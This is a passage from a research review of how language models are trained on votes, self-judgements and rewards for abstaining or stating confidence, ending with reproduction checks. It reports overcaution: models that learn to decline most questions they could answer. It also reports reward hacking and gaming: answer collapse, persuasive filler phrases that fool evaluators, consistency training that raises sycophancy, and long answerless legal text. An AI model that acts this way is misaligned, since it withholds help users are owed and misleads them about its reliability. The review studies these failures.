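Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics questions without answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 63.6 | 76.4 |
| GRPO with true answers | 51.8 | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| Majority vote | 51.0 | 67.8 | 78.2 |
| CoVo | 51.2 | 68.2 | 78.4 |

CoVo and the voting reward both performed almost as well as training on true answers. CoVo's leads over voting on MATH-500 were only one, two and one problems out of 500. The better argument for CoVo is stability, since its reward continued to track correctness in a training run where the voting reward became less accurate. But a model can still score well under CoVo by committing to an answer in its first line and never reconsidering, which gives high consistency and low volatility even if the answer is wrong.

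### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained with a voting reward for much longer. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, sampled 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on three others.

Peak accuracy was about double the untrained model's with each of the three training sets. With two of them, MATH and past problems from the AIME competition, the peak matched that of training on true answers within statistical error. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy with true answers, and then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept improving.

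As accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

Three changes helped:

- Early stopping needed true answers for only 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough to find the stopping point.
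- Fixed labels came from a single round of voting by the untrained model. Training on them was more stable and about as accurate, because the labels did not change as the model did. Giving every question the same answer would then earn little reward.
- Easier problems delayed the collapse. With the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy kept rising over three passes and reached roughly the level of training with true answers on the whole set. The size of the majority was enough to identify easy problems, so this selection required no answer key.

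Fang and colleagues use a similar filter, which discards questions with a very small or very large majority. They report that removing the filter led to reward hacking.

The collapse may depend on a steady supply of new questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave nearly every problem one fixed answer. Its repeated attempts at a problem then earned equal rewards, so further training changed the model very little, and accuracy held up. On a large set, the model keeps meeting new questions, so training continues to reward any habit that makes its answers agree regardless of the question.

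### Other models and other rewards

A model specialised in mathematics is a favourable case because its votes on mathematics problems are often right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also tried the same reward on general Qwen and Llama models, and on science and graph problems as well as mathematics. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved. Qwen2.5-3B did improve on science questions for a while, but after 500 updates it collapsed towards a single output.

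They also tested self-certainty, which rewards a model for confidence in its own token predictions. It led to collapse in every setting. Confidence is even easier to raise than agreement, since a model can become more confident without changing any of its answers.

The results depended heavily on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on about 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. The voting reward then produced substantial gains on held-out problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not lead to these gains. Voting appears to strengthen abilities a model already has, and to fail when the model has too little ability to begin with.

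A model can also judge its own answers directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) gives an evaluator a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", then uses the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the reward. The evaluator can be the model being trained. With this reward, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost exactly as it did when trained with the true answers.

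Much longer training again ended in collapse, with the reward still rising as accuracy fell. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases made most of them more likely to rate an answer correct.

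Rentschler and Roberts got better results when they gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The logarithm may also have helped, as an example with invented probabilities shows. If a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an unlabelled problem, the reward rises by 0.10. On a labelled problem, an evaluator that can see the answer might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.001 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 6.9 in reward. One labelled problem can then count for about as much as 70 unlabelled ones. So few labels may not be enough for questions whose answers are harder to compare than a single number.

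### Why wrong votes can cancel

Training on votes can match training on true answers for a surprisingly long time, even though a wrong vote reinforces a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of prompts instead of single prompts.

Each prompt in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction in which training on that prompt alone would move the model's parameters. Training adds up these gradients and makes one update. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote on a prompt therefore does little harm to the model's response to that prompt unless many other wrong votes move the parameters in the same direction.

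Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from true answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from votes. Then

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. Here $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the useful step that goes missing, and has nothing to do with a KL penalty. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{true}}\|$, measures how far the votes also push the model in some other direction.

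Random errors mostly cause shrinkage. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value changes from $r$ to

$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, which leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the original advantage. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

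Proposition 2 in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* covers wrong votes in general:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with a wrong vote and $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch. The typical size of a prompt's gradient under true answers is $s_g$, and the typical size of a wrong vote's sideways error is $s_e$. The alignments $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ measure how similar the gradients and the errors, respectively, are across prompts. An alignment of zero means no shared direction.

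If $\rho_e = 0$, the total error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Misdirection therefore approaches zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, the error eventually grows as fast as the signal, and misdirection never falls below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. The table shows the difference when 30% of votes are wrong, with $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$.

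| Prompts per batch | Misdirection if $\rho_e = 0$ | Misdirection if $\rho_e = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Wilson and colleagues tested this by altering the rewards for one fixed set of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped about as many, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions. They then estimated the cosine between each version's expected update and the update from true rewards. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, and a negative cosine means their directions are partly opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

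| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping even 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update intact. The same number of flips pushed the model away from the true update when they had a common cause and all favoured shorter solutions.

Real votes behaved like the random flips. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimated cosine between the updates from votes and the true updates was between 1.00 and 1.01, and the errors of wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as random rewards. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 prompts. The update from votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 prompts, because the other prompts outweighed the wrong labels. Rewards that favour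 the same kind of solution on every prompt did worse, with a cosine of 0.90 for a confidence reward called INTUITOR and −0.42 for one based on length alone.

Rahman and colleagues tested more realistic errors than random flips by replacing true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the label a wrong vote would usually supply. Wrong labels on up to 30% of the prompts did little harm in most settings. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, but the results for Llama, and for Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated once 50% were wrong.

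### Equivalent steps, different results

Wilson and colleagues stress that the equivalence is "local". It compares two updates from the same parameters, and two training runs can still diverge. In their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, 20 updates on true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while 20 updates on votes raised it only to 77.2%. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 26.2 and 23.7 points respectively. Training on votes had mostly brought the accuracy of single answers up to that of the model's existing vote.

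The errors were also slightly correlated across updates. The average cosine between the errors of different updates was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true signal. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk over the nine updates measured.

This does not rule out the collapses. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 20 updates of 256 prompts, while accuracy on DAPO began to fall only after 400 or more updates of 16 prompts. Under Proposition 2, errors can cancel only while they share no direction, and a model that gives every question the same answer makes an error that all questions share. Once one answer starts to win votes on many unrelated prompts, those prompts all push the model in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues' collapse proposition describes each prompt in isolation, but it describes the whole run better as the errors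 align. This account fits both sets of results but remains a conjecture, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse to see whether the errors become more aligned first.

Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show that the first update can be a poor predictor of how training turns out. Wilson and colleagues estimated a cosine of 0.997 for the model's votes on mathematics problems, but Rahman and colleagues found no improvement when they trained it on votes. Its MATH-500 accuracy did rise by 4 points with the voting reward Zhang and colleagues tested and by 5 points with Fang and colleagues' method. The studies used different problems and settings, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will work.

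The findings also conflict on fixed labels, which are votes taken from the untrained model. Shafayat and colleagues found them about as useful as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found them nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but they delivered far less of the true update as training went on. Fixed labels may be safer for long runs and fresh ones faster for short runs, but neither study tested this trade-off directly.

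### Factual questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where two conditions help voting. Wrong answers tend to be specific to each problem, and a skill learned on one problem can correct the answer to another. Wilson and colleagues saw such corrections on hard problems left out of training. The model's vote was wrong on 66 of these problems before training. After training, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

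Factual errors can share a cause. A model that confuses the year a book was written with the year it was published will make this mistake for many books, and its votes will be wrong in the same way. Training on those votes would strengthen the confusion, just as the flips by length strengthened a preference for short solutions, and larger batches would not prevent this.

For isolated facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, the errors may well cancel. But the model cannot learn a missing birthday from the other prompts in the batch, as it can a missing skill. It would probably give one invented date every time instead of three different ones. Its accuracy would be no worse, but users could no longer tell from its answers that it was guessing. A sign of this appears even in mathematics. In Wilson and colleagues' voting run, the share of answers that matched the majority was 9 points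 higher than accuracy at the start and 15 points higher at the end. With true answers in place of the majority vote, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test any. Other studies offer some evidence but do not settle the question. After training on mathematics with CoVo, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 71.2% to 74.4% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Fang and colleagues' version of the same model improved from 32.1% to 33.9% on the science and technology questions of MMLU-Pro, but stayed at 41.9% on social science. These results only show whether mathematical training carries over to other subjects, because neither model had voted on factual questions in training. Rahman and colleagues did train models on votes in science, but only the mathematics-specialised models improved in that subject.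 A direct test would train a model on votes about common misconceptions and measure both its accuracy and how closely its errors align.

### Consistency between different questions

*Position* argues that developers should optimise self-consistency despite such risks, because ordinary training scores each answer separately and misses failures that appear only when answers are compared. A sycophantic model, one that adapts its answers to the user's opinions, may sound sensible in every conversation. The problem becomes visible when the model answers the same question differently for a user with a different opinion. A consistency term can penalise that change directly, often without requiring a correct answer for comparison.

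The proposal goes beyond repeated and reworded questions. It defines a relation between inputs and the relation their outputs should then have, and scores the outputs 0 if they have it and −1 if they do not. For example, the model's verdicts on two contradictory statements should differ, so a model that answers "True" to everything would score −1 on such pairs.

Two contradictory statements can both be false, as with the claims that a bridge opened in 1931 and that it opened in 1934. A rule that requires opposite verdicts would force the model to accept one of them, while a rule that only forbids accepting both would allow the model to reject every statement. Pairing each statement with its exact negation avoids both problems, because exactly one of the two is true and the rule can require opposite verdicts. But a model that gets every verdict wrong would still satisfy this rule perfectly,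 so training also needs a source of information about what is true besides the consistency score.

*Position* accepts this need, so its objectives keep a term for real data or rewards. It also cites Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can increase sycophancy in models built to study it. The penalty for changing an answer when the user expresses an opinion falls to zero if the model ignores the opinion, but also if it gives the flattering answer whether or not the user expresses one.

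## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A model that answers "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday has become more reliable, even if it has learned nothing new. But declining to answer is the easiest way to lower a hallucination rate, and some rewards described earlier encouraged it unintentionally. The copy penalty led one model to decline most questions, and the all-or-nothing retrieval reward gives "I don't know" the full reward.

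In an extreme case, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *TruthRL* that they fine-tuned a model with R-Tuning, which replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the knowledge. They then tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4% because the model declined 91.3% of the problems.

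### Counting the declined questions

This invented example shows how four models might handle the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Declines half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Declines where it is unsure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83 |
| Answers only the easiest | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

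Random refusals halve the number of wrong answers, so a lower error rate does not show that a model is refusing the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions is a better test, because it stays at 60% if the refusals are random. But this measure ranks the last model first, although that model gives only nine right answers. If the abstention rate is also reported, readers can work out the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. For example, the last model attempts 10% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, which is 9% of all questions.

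Which of these models is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the third model scores highest, with a net score of 40. If a wrong answer cancels out ten, the last model scores highest, though declining every question would score higher still. Setting a reward for abstention in training involves the same kind of choice about how much an error counts.

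### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns $r_c$, a wrong one $r_w$ and a refusal $r_a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $pr_c + (1-p)r_w$ on average by answering. This exceeds $r_a$ when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| +1 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.82 |

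The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which any guess is worth making. The second row shows the rewards TruthRL uses, and the third shows the correctness term of a method called KnowRL. Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's rewards gives +1, −2 and 0 without changing the threshold, so the penalty for an error is twice the reward for a right answer.

### How a small bonus can silence a weak model

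Suppose a model has a 45% chance of being right on every question and has no signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering earns −0.1 on average. The best policy is then to answer everything if a refusal earns −0.11, and to answer nothing if a refusal earns −0.09.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know", and varied the reward for choosing "I don't know". Without that extra option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5% correctly. The table below shows the percentages of questions the models answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined after training.

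| Reward for declining | Threshold (%) | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

At Granite's starting accuracy, answering everything earns about −0.06, less than the 0 it would earn by declining everything. Answering everything earns Qwen 0.35, slightly more than the highest refusal reward in the table. This fits the results. Granite's refusals jumped from 7% to 78% when the refusal reward rose from −0.25 to 0, while Qwen's increased gradually. The percentages are rough because the test had only about 100 questions.

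Declining every question was probably not Granite's best policy, even when declining earned a reward of 0.3. If it had kept the answers it gave when declining earned 0, it would have earned about 0.32 per question instead of 0.30. That difference is within sampling error, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why training may go past the best policy.

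They let a model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$ and decline otherwise. With rewards of +1, $-\lambda$ and 0, the average reward changes with $v$ at the rate

$$\sigma'(v)\,[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda]$$

and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ pulls $v$ back towards its starting value $v_0$ at the rate $\beta\,\sigma'(v)(v - v_0)$. The shared factor $\sigma'(v)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but below 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred. The reward for answering and the pull of the KL penalty therefore fade together, just when the model needs one of them to start answering again.

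If every question had its own $v$, training would still settle close to the right threshold. But questions share the model's parameters, so if answering loses reward on average, the model also learns to decline questions it can answer. The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one experiment had stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover. The theorems cover simplified models, not ordinary transformers, which use the same parameters for answering and declining.

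GRPO adds a further distortion when the model rarely answers. If a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven refusals, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A developer may set $\lambda = 4.5$ so that the model answers only when it is more than 82% confident, but when answers are this rare, training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

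Refusals can also be too rare for training to reinforce. Before training, Granite almost never said "I don't know" to open mathematics questions. After GRPO with a refusal reward of −0.25, it answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly, and never declined. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it before GRPO on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After GRPO with a refusal reward of −0.5, this version answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 39%. That was 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 31 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 57%, compared with 66% for the version that never declined, so the random labels had not taught it which questions to decline.

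*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead sets the refusal reward separately for each question. It estimates the model's chance of being right before training and gives a larger reward for declining when that chance is low. A penalty calculated over the whole batch counters drift towards refusing every question.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues give +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all −1, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The three-valued reward makes the refusals more likely. In general, a refusal scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the update itself applies the threshold of 1/2 to the share of attempted answers that are right.

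Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing used CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Only some of the tests supplied retrieved documents. The truthfulness score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table gives averages over the four sets. The "two-valued" reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Model and training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Accuracy on attempted (%) | Truthfulness |
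|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with documents, none | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41 | −16.4 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52 | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without documents, none | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27 | −38.7 |
| Two-valued reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 29 | −42.0 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59 | 5.7 |

When given documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL had a hallucination rate 28.9 percentage points lower than the one trained with the two-valued reward, a relative reduction of 61%. Its truthfulness score was 21.1 points higher, but its accuracy was 7.8 points lower. Its abstention rate was 36.8%, compared with almost zero for the other model.

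The model therefore avoided nearly four wrong answers for every right answer it gave up. Declining the same number of questions at random would have eliminated slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so TruthRL had taught the model something about when it was likely to be wrong.

The downside was greater without documents. Qwen declined more than two-thirds of the questions and answered fewer correctly than before training, although its accuracy on the questions it attempted more than doubled.

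On MuSiQue, the hardest set, every model in the comparison had a negative truthfulness score, which is worse than the zero a program would have scored by always answering "I don't know."

On CRAG with documents, Llama declined 15.4% of questions when the reward for refusing was −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5, without a collapse like Granite's. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, 37.2, compared with 30.8 at −0.5 and 34.7 at 0.5. But that score uses the same weights as the reward they chose. If each refusal counted as half a right answer, a weighting they use elsewhere to compare methods, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2.

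On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two named things, Llama gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it gave more right ones. Its right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, and its refusals from 10.7% to 14.6%. Wei and colleagues do not report a result for the two-valued reward on these questions, so ordinary training on right answers may explain much of the rise in right answers. The hallucination rate on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2% when measured with judge models from three families, so the result does not depend on a single judge.

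### KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward refusals more generously and also check the facts in the model's reasoning. The total is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format term is +1 if the reasoning and answer have the required labels and −1 otherwise. The correctness term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The last term is the factual precision of the reasoning, which GPT-4o-mini judges against passages retrieved from a knowledge base. This term is zero if the reasoning contains no facts.

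If this precision is the same whether the model answers or declines, the threshold stays at 2/3. If it is $f_a$ when the model answers and $f_r$ when it declines, the condition $3p - 1 + f_a > 1 + f_r$ gives

$$p > \frac{2 + f_r - f_a}{3}$$

A model that states one safe fact and then declines to answer has $f_r = 1$. If only 40% of the facts in its reasoning are supported when it does answer, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 87%. However, Amatya and colleagues describe the term as scoring the reasoning only for wrong answers, which would instead make guessing slightly more attractive.

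Ren and colleagues report that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters reduced its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, by 20.3 percentage points. The table breaks down the results on their sample of 300 questions.

| Reward | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.3 |
| Format only | 2.0 | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Format and facts | 2.0 | 80.7 | 17.3 |
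| Format and correctness | 2.0 | 60.7 | 37.3 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| All three, −1 for declining | 1.0 | 78.7 | 20.3 |

The model gave five right answers both before and after training, so the whole reduction in wrong answers came from refusals. Refusing was the right response to most questions, since the model answered almost none of them correctly. But the results do not show that it had learned which questions it could answer. If it had refused at random, it would still have given three or four right answers, a difference too small to measure here.

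The factual check contributed little to the reduction in wrong answers. Without the correctness term, the check increased wrong answers. With that term, it reduced them by 3 percentage points, or nine questions. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the check to the format and correctness terms raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3% and right answers from 4.0% to 6.7%, because the model declined fewer questions.

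When declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the threshold for answering fell to zero. The refusal rate rose for a while, then dropped as the model learned to guess. So most of KnowRL's effect came from the refusal reward, which can also make a model decline too often. In a later test by Amatya and colleagues, the released model declined 93% of questions.

### Responses without an answer

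A reward can also make a model answer less often even when it doesn't score abstention. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on appearance. It counted citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). It measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of responses that ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. Wrong answers also fell, from 40.0% to about 3.7%, so a hallucination rate that counted only wrong answers would have shown a large improvement. The model wrote long, formal text that reached no conclusion, without the warning that "I don't know" would have given readers.

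Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never giving an answer is an optimal policy under such a reward, provided that the model can write equally impressive text with or without an answer. But they acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that the 256-token limit on responses may have cut off answers the model would have given. The answer came last, the reward would have kept increasing with length past the limit, and by the end of training responses filled all 256 tokens. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations. Too few answers remained to tell whether the model kept its legal ability. On the main test, 23 of about 35 were right, but on a smaller one only one of five was.

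Their own diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, also failed. It runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to detect responses that merely look like a lawyer's work. Its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but the score depended almost entirely on response length. After training, nearly every response scored about 0.99, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. A citation check did not help either. All 12 case names it extracted from a set of post-training responses had a plausible form, but that does not establish that the cases exist.

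The reward ignored both correctness and format, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that include them. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bonus for correct answers would need a weight above about 2 for a bare correct "Yes" to score as well as a long essay. Requiring the answer at the start of the response would be a simpler fix.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

From a refusal, the reader learns only that the model's confidence was below a threshold the developer set before training. A model could instead answer every question and state its probability of being right, but a poorly chosen reward for this statement can encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model gained its stated confidence $q$ when right and lost $q$ when wrong. Its average reward would be $q(2p-1)$, where $p$ is its actual probability of being right. Whenever $p$ is above one half, the model would maximize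 its reward by claiming certainty.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because the average score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the minimum is at $q = p$. For one answer with a 70% chance of being right, the scores are:

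| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Used alone as a penalty, this rule has a loophole. A model can give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of zero and achieve a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

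$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the answer most likely to be correct always gets the highest average reward. The honest 70% answer gets 0.49 on average, and the deliberately wrong one gets 0.

The rule must also be bounded for this to work. Under the logarithmic score, which is proper but unbounded, a model that honestly gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer.

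Damani and colleagues used this reward with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the passages needed for the answers so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | Calibration error elsewhere |
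|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The model trained only for right answers barely improved when prompted to analyse its uncertainty, with a calibration error of 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the Brier term.

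A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If this model had stated 62% confidence every time, its calibration error on HotpotQA would have been close to zero. Its Brier score would have been about 0.24, only slightly worse than its actual score of 0.21. More direct evidence is that a randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of carrying higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When training rewarded only right answers, that figure was 50%, no better than chance. The model had learned to recognise some of its errors but still missed many.

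Stated confidence also lets developers choose the abstention threshold after training. They could use the same model in a quiz, showing answers above 50% confidence, and in a hospital, showing only those above 95%. Che and colleagues recommend training models to state their confidence as a way to repair the collapse they describe. The model always states a confidence $q$, and the average Brier score changes with $q$ at a rate of $2(q-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. The training signal therefore disappears only when the confidence is accurate. In their language-model experiments, the number of questions answered, accuracy and calibration all improved with this training. But the threshold's reliability depends on how well calibrated the model is on the questions users ask, and Damani and colleagues report a large calibration error, 0.21, on unfamiliar datasets.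 On those datasets, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

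## Do published gains survive independent testing?

Nearly all the results described so far come from the people who built the method being tested. They choose the model, the questions, the judge and the metric, and they have little reason to tune rival methods. Amatya and colleagues report the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods. None reproduced in full, and in a shared test none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. This is stronger evidence against some methods than others, because some of the rebuilt versions differ considerably from the originals.

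### The five methods

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on unfamiliar facts makes it invent more. So they fine-tune the model on its own answers for factual requests and on human-written answers for other requests. They then apply DPO to two sets of answer pairs, ranking one by factual precision and the other by how well the answer follows the instruction.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) use KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each text instead of a preference pair. They label whole answers by $F_1@100$ and single sentences by whether evidence supports every claim. They draw fresh samples in each of three rounds and mix in general preference data.

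KnowRL applies its three-part reward after a supervised "cold-start" stage. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built from precision, detail and relevance.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model can answer it correctly and whether its answers agree in meaning. It describes this "knowledge state" in the prompt and trains the model with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on. A second model then corrects the answers using retrieved passages.

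### Each method in its own setting

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method with its original models, data and metrics, as far as they could obtain them. The team also tested the trained models that the FactAlign and KnowRL developers had released. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released material, but only the FAITH group had replied by the time they wrote up the study.

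| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, compared with standard alignment | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
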